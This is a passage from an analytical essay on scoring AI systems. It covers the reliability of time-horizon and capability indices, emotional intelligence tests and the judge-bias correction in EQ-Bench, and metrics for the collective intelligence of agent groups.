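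Of the five scales, only the time horizon has a natural unit and a true zero. A horizon of 20 hours is twice a horizon of 10 hours, whatever the unit of time. But this ratio compares the lengths of tasks, and Lewis shows that it measures ability poorly. If every extra hour were an equal gain in ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

Like hours, doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although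 both are tenfold increases.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and has to estimate the time for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast they improve.

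When METR changes its tasks, the unit stays the same but the values can shift. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which considerably raised the estimated pace of progress, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even the new collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. It adds that the update showed the importance of defining which tasks the measure should represent.

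The November update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A model with a horizon of 27 hours on checkable software tasks can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours.

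### A straight line and an exponential

The best models gain a steady number of points on the ECI each year, while their time horizon grows exponentially. The two results are compatible. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is fairly close to METR's 3.6 months.

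Lewis describes the two graphs as essentially the same, with different vertical axes, and warns against treating their agreement as independent confirmation. Both showed progress speeding up in 2024, but designers choose tasks for both with current models in mind, so a change in the tasks could have caused the speedup in each graph. Neither graph can show whether intelligence is growing steadily or exponentially, because the answer changes when the same results are converted from points to hours.

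## Can a machine's emotional intelligence be scored?

AI IQ, the website that uses hand-drawn curves to turn benchmark results into an IQ, also gives language models an emotional quotient (EQ). This score is meant to show how well a model perceives, understands and manages emotions, which programming and mathematics benchmarks don't test.

The idea is older than language models. In *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence*, Picard, Vyzas and Healey (2001) argued that machine intelligence needs to include emotional intelligence, and they developed a way for a machine to recognize a person's emotional state from four physiological signals. Rosalind Picard, who directed research on emotion and computing at the MIT Media Lab, listed skills beyond recognizing emotions in *Toward Machines with Emotional Intelligence*, including noticing that you have annoyed or bored someone and knowing when to show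 emotion. To score such skills, researchers used tests that psychologists had written for people.

### Four abilities

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced their theory of emotional intelligence in 1990. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, define it as how well people reason about emotions and emotional information. Their test, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), covers four abilities:

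- perceiving emotions, such as naming the emotion on a face in a short video
- connecting emotions with thoughts and sensations, such as choosing the task that suits a given mood
- understanding emotions, such as predicting how a feeling will change after an event
- managing emotions, such as choosing a response that will have a particular emotional effect

According to *The Role of Intelligence Quotient and Emotional Intelligence in Cognitive Control Processes*, the publisher sets the mean of the original MSCEIT at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. An EQ on this test is therefore scaled like an IQ.

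Other psychologists treat emotional intelligence as a personality trait and ask people to rate themselves, for example by agreeing or disagreeing that they usually know how their friends feel. People can misjudge themselves, and a language model can answer "agree" even though the statement doesn't apply to it. An ability test like the MSCEIT instead sets problems with better and worse answers. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, describe this as the difference between how people perform at their best and how they behave from day to day.

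### Who decides what is right?

Almost nobody disputes that the number series 7, 10, 13, 16 continues with 19. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) has a harder kind of question. You have just finished an important project, and your boss complains that you neglected your other work. You are irritated, and you have to pick the two thoughts closest to your own:

- You should have organized your time better and kept all the projects going.
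- Bosses are never completely satisfied, and you have to accept it.
- The client was very happy with your work.
- Your boss is always unfair, and you should consider leaving if it goes on.

The test treats acceptance and positive thoughts as healthy ways to regulate an emotion, and blaming yourself or others as unhealthy ones. The second and third thoughts together therefore earn a full point, and the first and fourth earn nothing. But if the boss is right, only the first thought would help you do better next time. The scoring key is much easier to defend if the goal is to calm down than if it is to learn from a mistake. Fiori and colleagues make a similar point about hiding anger from a supervisor, which may protect the relationship but harm self-esteem.

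Test makers have tried several ways to set the answer key. Under consensus scoring, a person whose answer matches that of 75 percent of respondents gets 0.75 for the question. Mayer and his colleagues originally justified this by arguing that human emotional expression had evolved, so most people should read it correctly. Expert scoring works the same way but compares answers with those of a panel of emotion researchers. Fiori and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the two kinds of score on the parts of the MSCEIT, so the choice makes little difference in practice.

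A majority key can't give people credit for understanding emotions better than most. Fiori and colleagues looked for this problem in the answers of 729 Belgians, scored by the expert key. On most questions, the people with the highest estimated ability were not the most likely to choose the highest-scoring answer. The questions were also so easy that they couldn't distinguish between people near the top of the scale.

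For the 2025 revision, Mayer and colleagues gave eight psychologists manuals of relevant research and had them discuss their disagreements before settling the answer key. The panel dropped questions that had no clear answer. This process bases the key more closely on evidence, but dropping those questions may remove the ambiguous situations in which emotional intelligence matters most.

### An EQ of 117

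*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to place language models on a human EQ scale. The test has 40 questions. In each one, the test taker divides 10 points among four emotions to show how strongly someone would feel them. The standard answer comes from human participants. If it is 1, 2, 4 and 3, and a test taker answers 0, 2, 6 and 2, the distance between the answers is √(1 + 0 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4. *DialogueLLM* (2023) gives the formula that converts the average distance over all 40 questions into a quotient:

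EQ = 100 + 15 × (human mean distance − test taker's distance) / standard deviation

GPT-4 had an average distance of 1.89, which gave it an EQ of 117, higher than 89 percent of the human participants. DialogueLLM, a model trained specifically to recognize emotions in conversations, scored 109.

This EQ is based on human norms, unlike most machine quotients. But answers score highest when they are closest to the human standard, so a person with an accurate but uncommon insight loses points. Language models may be unusually good at guessing a typical response because they learn by predicting what people write.

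### Six models on five tests

The largest comparison with standard tests is by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. They gave six models five tests, ten times each, and compared the results with those of the 112 to 200 people who took each test in its original study. Most of the tests used answer keys based on theory or research instead of a vote.

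| Test | Basis of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most effective action | Expert judgment | 78% | 52% |
| Naming a likely emotion | Theory of what causes emotions | 78% | 60% |
| Recognizing blended emotions | Research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| Regulating your own emotions (GECo) | List of healthy and unhealthy strategies | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions (GECo) | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

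Every model beat the human average on every test. Across all five, the models averaged 81 percent and the people 56 percent.

The instructions may explain part of this lead. The GECo tests ask what the test taker would think or do, so some people probably answered honestly instead of looking for the best option. The models had their largest lead on these tests, at 30 points each, and their smallest on the two tests about recognizing what someone else feels, at 18 points each. The instructions can't explain the whole lead, because the models also led by 26 points on the test that asks directly for the most effective action.

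The models' training data may also have included test questions, since those for three of the tests are available online. But the models' lead was no smaller on the emotion regulation test, whose questions are copyrighted and harder to find.

Questions that were easier for people also tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 questions. As with the IQ puzzles, this is modest evidence of measurement invariance.

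Schlegel and colleagues then had GPT-4 write new questions and answer keys for all five tests. In a separate study, raters judged 88 percent of the new situations not very similar to any original, so most were not just rewordings. In total, 467 people each took the old and new versions of one of the five tests. They averaged 62 percent on the originals and 63 percent on the new versions, and Schlegel and colleagues concluded that the difficulty was equivalent.

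That average combines large differences in opposite directions. Scores rose from 69 to 93 percent on the new test of effective actions and fell from 68 to 47 percent on the new test of blended emotions, where few people agreed with the answer key on several questions. Writing a workable question requires more than answering one, because the writer also has to invent the situation and the wrong answers. But GPT-4's questions still had to be tried on people before anyone could use them as a test.

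### Good answers and good conversations

A person can know that listening helps and still interrupt. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that language models have an advantage over people because they don't get tired or moody, so they could apply their knowledge reliably in every conversation.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested whether models that know more about emotions are also better at emotional conversation. They wrote 480 items in English and Chinese and gave them to nine models. Some items had a correct answer, such as which emotion a speaker was hiding. Others called for an emotional conversation, which Lv and colleagues rated by comparing models in pairs. Some of the English results follow, with each model's rank among the nine.

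| Model | Correct answers | Rank | Conversation rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 1 | 1041 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 2 | 949 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 3 | 1079 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 6 | 1263 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% | 7 | 1164 | 2 |

The three models with the best answers all did worse in conversation than the next two. Qwen3 came last in both, so the order wasn't simply reversed. In one Chinese conversation, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed possible solutions, which is often not what an upset person wants.

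Even the conversation rating combines different skills. In English, GPT-5 ranked second at helping users regulate their emotions, but last at matching their emotions and at sounding natural. Whether it is good at emotional conversation depends on how much weight each skill gets.

Lv and colleagues also found that no model correctly identified more than 38 percent of hidden emotions in English. Some of these errors are debatable. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague asks whether there are any specific suggestions. The answer key lists the colleague's emotion as aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models answered grievance, as plenty of people might.

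*AttuneBench* (2026) used 200 real conversations between people and models, so the people who had the feelings could supply the correct answers. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* reports that different models led on different measures. Mistral Large was the best at predicting the kind of behavior a user wanted, but it identified the user's preferred reply only 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Five of the 11 models tended to rank replies in the opposite order from the users.

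A test that scores only one reply can't detect whether a model's replies get worse over a long conversation. *EmoHarbor* (2026) tested models in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, and the replies of one model, Doubao-Pro, became noticeably more repetitive and formulaic as the conversation went on.

### EQ-Bench 3 and its judge

Having people rate thousands of conversations is expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The best-known one for emotional intelligence is EQ-Bench 3, by the developer Samuel Paech. LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* describes 45 scenarios, most with prewritten messages over three turns. In a typical scenario, the model being tested plays a part in a family quarrel or a conflict at work, and must state what it and the others are thinking and feeling before it replies. In other scenarios, it analyzes a transcript.

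The judge, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, can score each conversation on a rubric from 0 to 100. EQ-Bench calls this cheaper but less able to separate the best models than the other method, in which the judge sees two models' responses to the same scenario. It decides which is better, and by how much, on eight criteria such as empathy, depth of insight and social dexterity. Software then finds the set of Elo ratings that best fits all the comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a difference in rating corresponds to an expected win rate:

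win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of their comparisons. EQ-Bench normalizes its ratings, so the formula applies only roughly. Because Elo ratings are relative, a rating of 1500 doesn't mean that people would find a model's replies helpful.

EQ-Bench lets users replace the judge with another model. In an example from its documentation, Mistral Medium 3 judges itself against Mistral Large and scores higher, 1273 to 1127. Medium may have been better, but the scores can't show that because Medium was also the judge.

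### A deduction of 200 points, or 300

AI IQ's EQ combines a model's EQ-Bench rating with its rating from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. As VentureBeat explains, AI IQ converts each rating into an implied EQ and averages the two. A Claude model judges EQ-Bench, so AI IQ subtracts points from every Anthropic model's EQ-Bench rating before converting it. In May 2026 the deduction was 200 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 still had the highest EQ, about 132. AI IQ later raised the deduction to 300 points.

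By the formula above, a 200-point lead means winning 76 percent of comparisons, and a 300-point lead means winning 85 percent. The smaller deduction therefore assumes that the judge would prefer a Claude model to an equally good rival about 76 percent of the time, and the larger one assumes about 85 percent.

The size of the deduction can affect the ranking. If 10 rating points equaled one EQ point, raising the deduction by 100 would lower each Anthropic model's EQ by 5 points, because this rating counts for half of the EQ. The top models' EQs may well differ by less than that.

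There is good evidence that model judges have such biases. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than one percent of judgments. Removing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8 percent, so the judges seem to favor a writing style more than a name.

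The size of the bias varies too much between judges for one judge's estimate to be applied to another. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for the quality of the answers and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, that two weaker Claude models hardly did, and that Llama 3 8B rated its own more harshly. It also estimated family bias, the tendency to favor other models from the same company, and found none in Llama or Mistral models. AI IQ's correction mainly addresses family bias, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 is judging newer Claude models. These results support some correction, but they don't show whether it should be 50 points or 300.

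To justify a number, someone would have to separate favoritism from real quality. A high score from Claude could mean that the judge is biased or that the other Claude model is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) handles this by comparing a judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of the same answers. For EQ-Bench, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Rating from Claude | Rating from human raters |
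|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model | 1500 | 1380 |
| A rival | 1400 | 1400 |

The Anthropic model leads by 100 points with Claude as the judge and trails by 20 with human raters, so the judge has added 120 points in its favor. If many pairs of models gave results near 200, with a narrow interval, deducting 200 points would be reasonable, but no single deduction would be fair to every Anthropic model if the results ranged from 0 to 400.

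Model judges from several other companies could replace some of the human raters. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this kind of design, with the judge's origin as one of the conditions in a fully crossed comparison. By EQ-Bench's estimate, judging costs roughly $10 to $20 per model for a full rating, so repeating it for 50 models with another judge would cost $500 to $1,000. At least some human ratings would still be necessary, though. Other judges may have biases of their own, and the AttuneBench results suggest that some models are poor judges of what people want. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), which tests empathy in spoken replies, found that model judges agreed with people about overall quality but were unreliable on the finer details of vocal expression.

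### Rewarding style

A judge may also reward replies for how they sound. *HAL* (2026) trained small language models to sound more human. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rose from 41 to 49 on EQ-Bench 3, but its scores on EmoBench, which tests reasoning about emotions, rose by only 2 and 4 percentage points. A 1-billion-parameter model rose from 23 to 27 on EQ-Bench 3, while its EmoBench scores fell slightly. A third model improved clearly on both, so style may not explain all the gains.

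Sounding natural is arguably part of emotional skill, since an upset person may find a stilted reply cold. EQ-Bench gives each model a separate rating for how humanlike it is and leaves that rating out of the Elo calculation. It also shortens the responses before comparing them, so that a model can't win by writing more. But any judge, human or machine, will find it hard to rate a reply's empathy without being influenced by its wording.

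Arena uses human voters, which avoids the problem of a Claude judge, but these voters have their own preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found that users of a similar leaderboard strongly preferred certain lengths and kinds of formatting, and that leaderboard adjusts its rankings for this. Arena's voters also judge every kind of request, so a model can raise its Arena rating, and therefore its EQ, by getting better at writing code.

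A reply can also be popular without giving good support. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes how people experience a supportive reply from what the reply does, such as soothing them, offering another way to see the situation or endorsing their view. Someone who has just quarreled with a friend may prefer a reply that takes their side, even if it makes the quarrel harder to resolve.

### Does a high EQ imply feeling?

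None of these scores shows that a model feels anything. A model can learn from text that people who lose a friend are usually sad, and answer questions about grief correctly, whether or not it has ever been sad.

Defenders of the tests can reply that they are meant to measure reasoning about emotions, not feeling. Mayer and colleagues define emotional intelligence as this kind of reasoning, and their test doesn't check whether human test takers feel sympathy either. Schlegel and colleagues similarly distinguish cognitive empathy, understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, feeling it with them. They claim only cognitive empathy for language models, and argue that a chatbot can give useful advice and help people feel understood without affective empathy.

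This reply works well for questions about other people's emotions, but less well for questions about the test taker's own. The GECo question about the boss asks what you would think when you are irritated, and a person's answer gives some evidence of how they cope with real irritation. The models got their highest average score, 86 percent, on that test. If they had no irritation to regulate, the score shows that they know which strategies psychologists recommend. That knowledge is useful in an adviser, but it is only part of what the test is meant to measure in people.

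## How can a group of cooperating machines be scored?

Researchers who study collective intelligence give groups of people something like an IQ. They have found that people who read emotions well tend to make their groups more capable. Engineers who build cooperative multiagent systems, in which two or more machines work on the same problem in a shared environment, want a similar score. Testing each machine separately isn't enough, because a group may solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, or may do worse than its best member would alone.

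### A general factor for human groups

In 2010 the organizational psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues had groups of people complete a range of tasks. Woolley reports in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* that a single factor predicted over 40 percent of the variance in the groups' performance. The researchers called it collective intelligence, by analogy with *g*, the general factor in individual test scores.

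The test that grew out of this work has four kinds of task. Groups think up ideas, choose answers (in a Sudoku puzzle, for example), settle conflicts of interest, and retype a text in a shared document without typing over one another. The tasks also differ in how much the members depend on each other. Sometimes they can work separately and combine the results, as when several people each write a chapter of a book. Sometimes they pass the work along, as on an assembly line. In the most demanding tasks, they build on one another's contributions so closely that nobody can trace the final product back to any one member.

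Woolley attributes high scores mostly to social factors. Groups do better if their members are good at judging what others think and feel, which also accounts for early findings that groups with more women scored higher. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) reports that the early studies found only a very weak correlation between a group's performance and the average or highest intelligence of its members.

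Other psychologists dispute this. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which the members' own IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups and the number of women had no clear effect. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analyzed earlier data and judged the evidence for a general factor weak. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies and again found the factor. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the factor exists and whether it is anything more than the members' individual ability.

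Either way, looking for such a factor requires testing many groups, each on many different tasks. Researchers who score machine groups have mostly used one kind of problem at a time, so their results can show which group is better at that problem, but not whether it would be better at others.

### Average reward per agent

*Factors of Collective Intelligence* (Chmait, Dowe and colleagues, 2016) extends the anytime test, designed for single agents, to groups. The agents move on a grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Two objects called Good and Evil move on the same grid in repeating patterns. An agent earns 1 point for sharing a cell with Good and half a point for being one cell away, and it loses the same amounts at those distances from Evil. Each agent sees only its own cell and the eight around it.

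The group's score is the average reward per agent and per step:

group score = total reward of all members / (number of members × number of steps)

If two agents collect 30 and 10 points in 50 steps, the score is 40 / (2 × 50), or 0.4. Chmait and colleagues averaged this score over 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, with a different task in each episode.

Most of their groups had ten simple agents, each of which moves to the neighboring cell with the highest reward, or at random if the rewards are all equal. The groups differed in how the members cooperated:

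- With signals, each agent adds artificial rewards to the cells around it, which guide the others.
- In an auction, the agent that sees the highest reward picks a target cell for everyone.
- With pooling, all the agents share what they see.
- With imitation, the agents follow an expert that knows where Good will go next, but only while the expert is in view.

The researchers used the uncertainty of the grid to measure how hard Good is to find. This uncertainty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to place the two objects. A 10 by 10 grid allows 100 × 99, or 9,900, placements, which gives a little over 13.2 bits. A 30 by 30 grid has just over 19.6 bits.

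| Agents | 13.2 bits | 15.6 bits | 19.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Signals | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Auction | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Pooling | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Imitation | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

At 13.2 bits, imitation is by far the best method. Pooling is ahead at 15.6 bits, and at 19.6 bits it scores three times as high as imitation. A likely reason is that agents can follow the expert only after they run into it. One agent sees nine cells, which is 9 percent of the small grid and 1 percent of the large one. Ten agents that pool their observations can see up to 10 percent of the large grid, and when one finds Good, they all have its location.

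An overall ranking would again depend on the weights. If the smallest and largest grids count equally, imitation scores 0.32 and pooling 0.30, but if the largest counts double, imitation scores 0.24 and pooling 0.27. The order also changes with time and group size. At 17.2 bits, auctions beat imitation for roughly the first 300 steps and then fell behind. At 17.8 bits, imitation beat auctions in groups of five, but auctions won in groups of ten or more.

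Chmait concludes in *Understanding and Measuring Collective Intelligence Across Different Cognitive Systems* that relying on an expert doesn't guarantee the best group performance. However, the imitation group's score excludes the expert's own rewards. Working alone, the expert scored 0.82 on the small grid and 0.71 on the large one. If it did equally well in the group and counted as an eleventh member, the group's score would rise from 0.57 to 0.60 on the small grid and from 0.07 to 0.13 on the large one. The choice of who counts as a member would nearly double the score on the large grid, but pooling and auctions would still beat imitation there, so Chmait's conclusion holds.

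### Scoring the group's vote

Halmes scored the group's joint answer instead of its members' rewards. In his simulations, each agent picks one of two answers to a question, the majority decides, and a coin flip settles ties. The score is a weighted average of the group's accuracy on problems of different difficulty.

This score can register a benefit that an average over members can't. Suppose three agents are each right 61.9 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. With p for this accuracy, the majority is right with probability

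p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 67.5%

The average member is still right only 61.9 percent of the time. Two such agents do no better than one, because a coin flip settles any disagreement. Halmes proves that a group with an even number of equally able agents does exactly as well as the same group with one agent fewer.

Adding weak agents to a group can lower its accuracy. If two agents that are right 51.8 percent of the time join one that is right 76.9 percent of the time, accuracy under majority voting drops to about 65 percent, because the two weak agents can outvote the strong one. Halmes also tested a voting rule that gives each agent a weight proportional to log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the agent's accuracy. For the same three agents, using natural logarithms, the strong agent's weight is 1.20 and each weak agent's is 0.07, so the strong agent always decides and accuracy stays at 76.9 percent.

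Even with weak agents, the accuracy of a simple majority vote approaches 100 percent as the group grows, but only if the agents' errors are independent. Copies of one language model probably share many errors, so voting should help them less than it helps agents whose errors are independent.

Groups can also gain by dividing the work. In another of Halmes's simulations, each agent was right 80.3 percent of the time on its own specialty and 57.6 percent of the time on another problem, so two specialists do best when each takes the problem it specializes in. A standard rule for choosing problems, modeled on ants, picked an agent's specialty only half the time, no better than chance. The rule made agents more likely to stay with whatever problem they were already working on, whether or not they were good at it.

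### Sorting systems into classes

László Iantovics goes further and treats the whole group as a black box. *MetrIntPairII*, the method in *Black-Box-Based Mathematical Modelling of Machine Intelligence Measuring*, needs just one number for each system on each problem. A human assessor chooses the problems and the number. For a team of drones and crawling robots that collects soil samples, the number might be a weighted sum of the new information gained, the fuel used and the time taken. The method then has four steps:

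1. Run all the systems on the same problems and record the results.
2. Check whether the results follow a normal curve. The assessor may decide to remove extreme results or transform the data.
3. Calculate a machine intelligence quotient (MIQ) for each system, which is the mean of its results if every system's results look normal and the median otherwise.
4. Test whether chance could explain the differences. If so, put all the systems in one class. If not, compare them in pairs and separate those that differ significantly.

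Step 4 begins with a single test of all the systems because separate tests produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference that isn't there, four independent tests have an 18.5 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of finding at least one.

Iantovics tried the method on three systems of artificial ants that look for the shortest round trip through 100 cities. Each ant builds a route city by city, favoring connections that are short or have a strong trail of artificial pheromone. Good routes get more pheromone, and all trails slowly evaporate. The Best-Worst Ant System also weakens the trail on the worst recent route. The Min-Max Ant System keeps every trail between two limits, so no connection is ruled out. In the Ant Colony System, an ant changes the trail slightly as it passes, which makes the others more likely to try different routes.

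Each system worked on 36 random maps, and its result on a map was the length of the best route it found, so a lower MIQ here means more intelligence. On one map the Min-Max system found a route of 1,192 units, the Ant Colony System one of 1,727 and the Best-Worst system one of 1,839. Iantovics's test ranked the three on each map and gave a statistic of 72. This is the highest value possible with three systems and 36 maps, so they must have finished in the same order every time. Iantovics put them in three separate classes, and removing two maps with extreme results did not change the classes.

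This is strong evidence that the Min-Max system was the best of the three on these maps with these settings. But all three used the same evaporation rate and the same balance between distance and pheromone, and the other two might do better with settings chosen for them.

The classes are harder to interpret. They depend on how many problems the assessor uses as well as on how far apart the systems are. Iantovics calculates that an assessor needs 34 problems to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two systems. With ten problems, the same two systems would often be placed in one class and counted as equally intelligent because there was too little data to separate them. With 10,000 maps, a system whose routes were a tenth of a percent shorter might get a class of its own. Classes can also overlap. If A doesn't differ significantly from B,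 nor B from C, but A differs significantly from C, then B belongs in a class with A and in another with C.

Scoring the group as a black box also ignores its size. A system with a thousand ants and one with ten would be judged by the same standard, even if the first used a hundred times as much computing power.

### How much of the work did the machine do?

Some groups include people. In a nuclear power plant, for example, operators and control computers run the plant together. Park, Kim and Lim (2001) proposed a way to separate the machine's contribution from the human one. They also called the result an MIQ. Ozkul and Genc restate the formula as follows:

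MIQ = CIQ − HIQ

CIQ = Σ aᵢ₁τᵢ + Σ aᵢ₂τᵢ

HIQ = Σ aᵢ₂τᵢ + Cₘₕ Σ aᵢ₁aⱼ₂fᵢⱼ + Cₕₘ Σ aᵢ₂aⱼ₁fᵢⱼ

Here τᵢ is the difficulty of task i. The value of aᵢ₁ is 1 if the machine's controller does the task and 0 if not, and aᵢ₂ works the same way for the human operator. CIQ, the control intelligence quotient, is therefore the total difficulty of the tasks they do. HIQ, the human intelligence quotient, is what the system requires of the operator, including the operator's own tasks and the effort of exchanging information with the machine. fᵢⱼ is the amount of information that passes from task i to task j, and the two C values, between 0 and 1, measure how hard it is to read the machine's output and to give it instructions. A well-designed interface has a value of about 0.05, roughly the effort of pressing a button.

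A heating system might involve four tasks: watching the temperature (difficulty 4), adjusting the gas (3), lighting the pilot flame (2) and choosing a temperature (1). The CIQ is the total, 10. If the owner of an old heater does all four tasks, the HIQ is also 10 and the machine's MIQ is 0. A new heater leaves the owner only the last task. If it sends the owner four units of information and receives two, and both C values are 0.05, the HIQ is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 and the MIQ is 8.7. If a confusing display raises Cₘₕ to 0.5, the HIQ rises to 3.1 and the MIQ falls to 6.9, although the heater does the same work.

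Subtracting the effort of using the machine makes sense, because a controller that needs constant explanation saves its operator less work. But the users themselves estimate the difficulties and the C values. The formula also doesn't measure how well a task is done, so a heater that did everything automatically but kept the house at 12 degrees would have a high MIQ. The formula measures how much work people have handed over to the machine, which is useful to know when planning a control room but isn't quite the same as intelligence.

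### Ten idle agents

Suppose ten agents average 0.4 on Chmait and colleagues' test, and ten idle agents that each score 0 join them. The group's average score falls to 0.2, although it collects as much reward as before. Other ways of combining the members' scores avoid this problem but have their own. In the table, each working agent uses one unit of computation, and the last column shows the total divided by the units used.

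| Group | Mean | Total | Best member | Total per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents scoring 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same ten, plus ten that are switched off | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same ten, plus ten that work but achieve nothing | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One agent scoring 0.9 and nine scoring 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| A hundred agents scoring 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

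The mean is a good measure when every member has to do well, as in a fleet of self-driving cars, but a poor one when only some need to succeed. Chmait and colleagues also arranged their agents in a tree, with information flowing upward. The agents at the top scored far above the group's average, because about half the group sat at the bottom and received no information from anyone. If the purpose was to get one agent to the target, the average understates how well the group did.

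The total suits work that adds up, such as collecting soil samples, and it ranks the hundred weak agents first. Duplicated work also raises the total. If a hundred agents report the same software bug, the total counts it a hundred times.

The best member's score is appropriate when one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof. However, it rises with the number of attempts even if no agent improves. If 20 agents each have an independent 10 percent chance of solving a problem, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. The group also has to recognize which member succeeded, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check but much harder for investment advice.

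Dividing by computation penalizes waste, but ratios favor small systems. Ozkul and Genc's cost-adjusted MIQ has the same problem. It divides a system's cost by the money value the buyer puts on its MIQ, so a lower ratio is better. A $100 system worth $200 to the buyer has a ratio of 0.5, and a $1,000 system worth $1,800 has a ratio of 0.56. The ratio favors the cheaper system, although it leaves the buyer $100 better off and the expensive one $800 better off. Ozkul and Genc also suggest continuing to upgrade as long as the extra benefit covers the extra cost, which would favor the expensive system.

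*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends a similar comparison for groups of language models. To compare two designs that differ by one agent, we need only consider the extra agent's benefits and drawbacks. By this rule, the ten idle agents add nothing to the original group and do not make it worse, which seems right.

All these measures assume that each member has a score. In Woolley's most demanding tasks, nobody can trace the product back to any one member, so there may be no sensible way to score members individually. In that case, it is better to score the product itself, as Halmes and Iantovics do, and to report the number of agents and the amount of computation they used alongside the score.

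### Language models on an equal budget

Knowing the computation matters because a group of ten language models can beat one model simply by doing ten times as much work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove this advantage. They compared single agents with groups on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and type of organization, using the same tools and prompts. Each member of a group got fewer rounds of work, and the single agent got more. They organized the groups in four ways:

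- In an independent group, the agents work separately and a program puts their results together without checking them.
- In a decentralized group, the agents debate until they agree.
- In a centralized group, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- A hybrid group has a lead agent, but the others can also exchange messages.

The table gives success rates averaged over the models, with the best type of group for each benchmark.

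| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralized |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralized |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralized |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid |
| PlanCraft | Making items in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid |

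Over all the benchmarks and types of group, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3 percent, but the results varied widely. Centralized groups did 81 percent better than the single agent in financial analysis, while independent groups did 70 percent worse in *Minecraft*. The results for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench are based on only 20 tasks each, so a difference of a point means very little.

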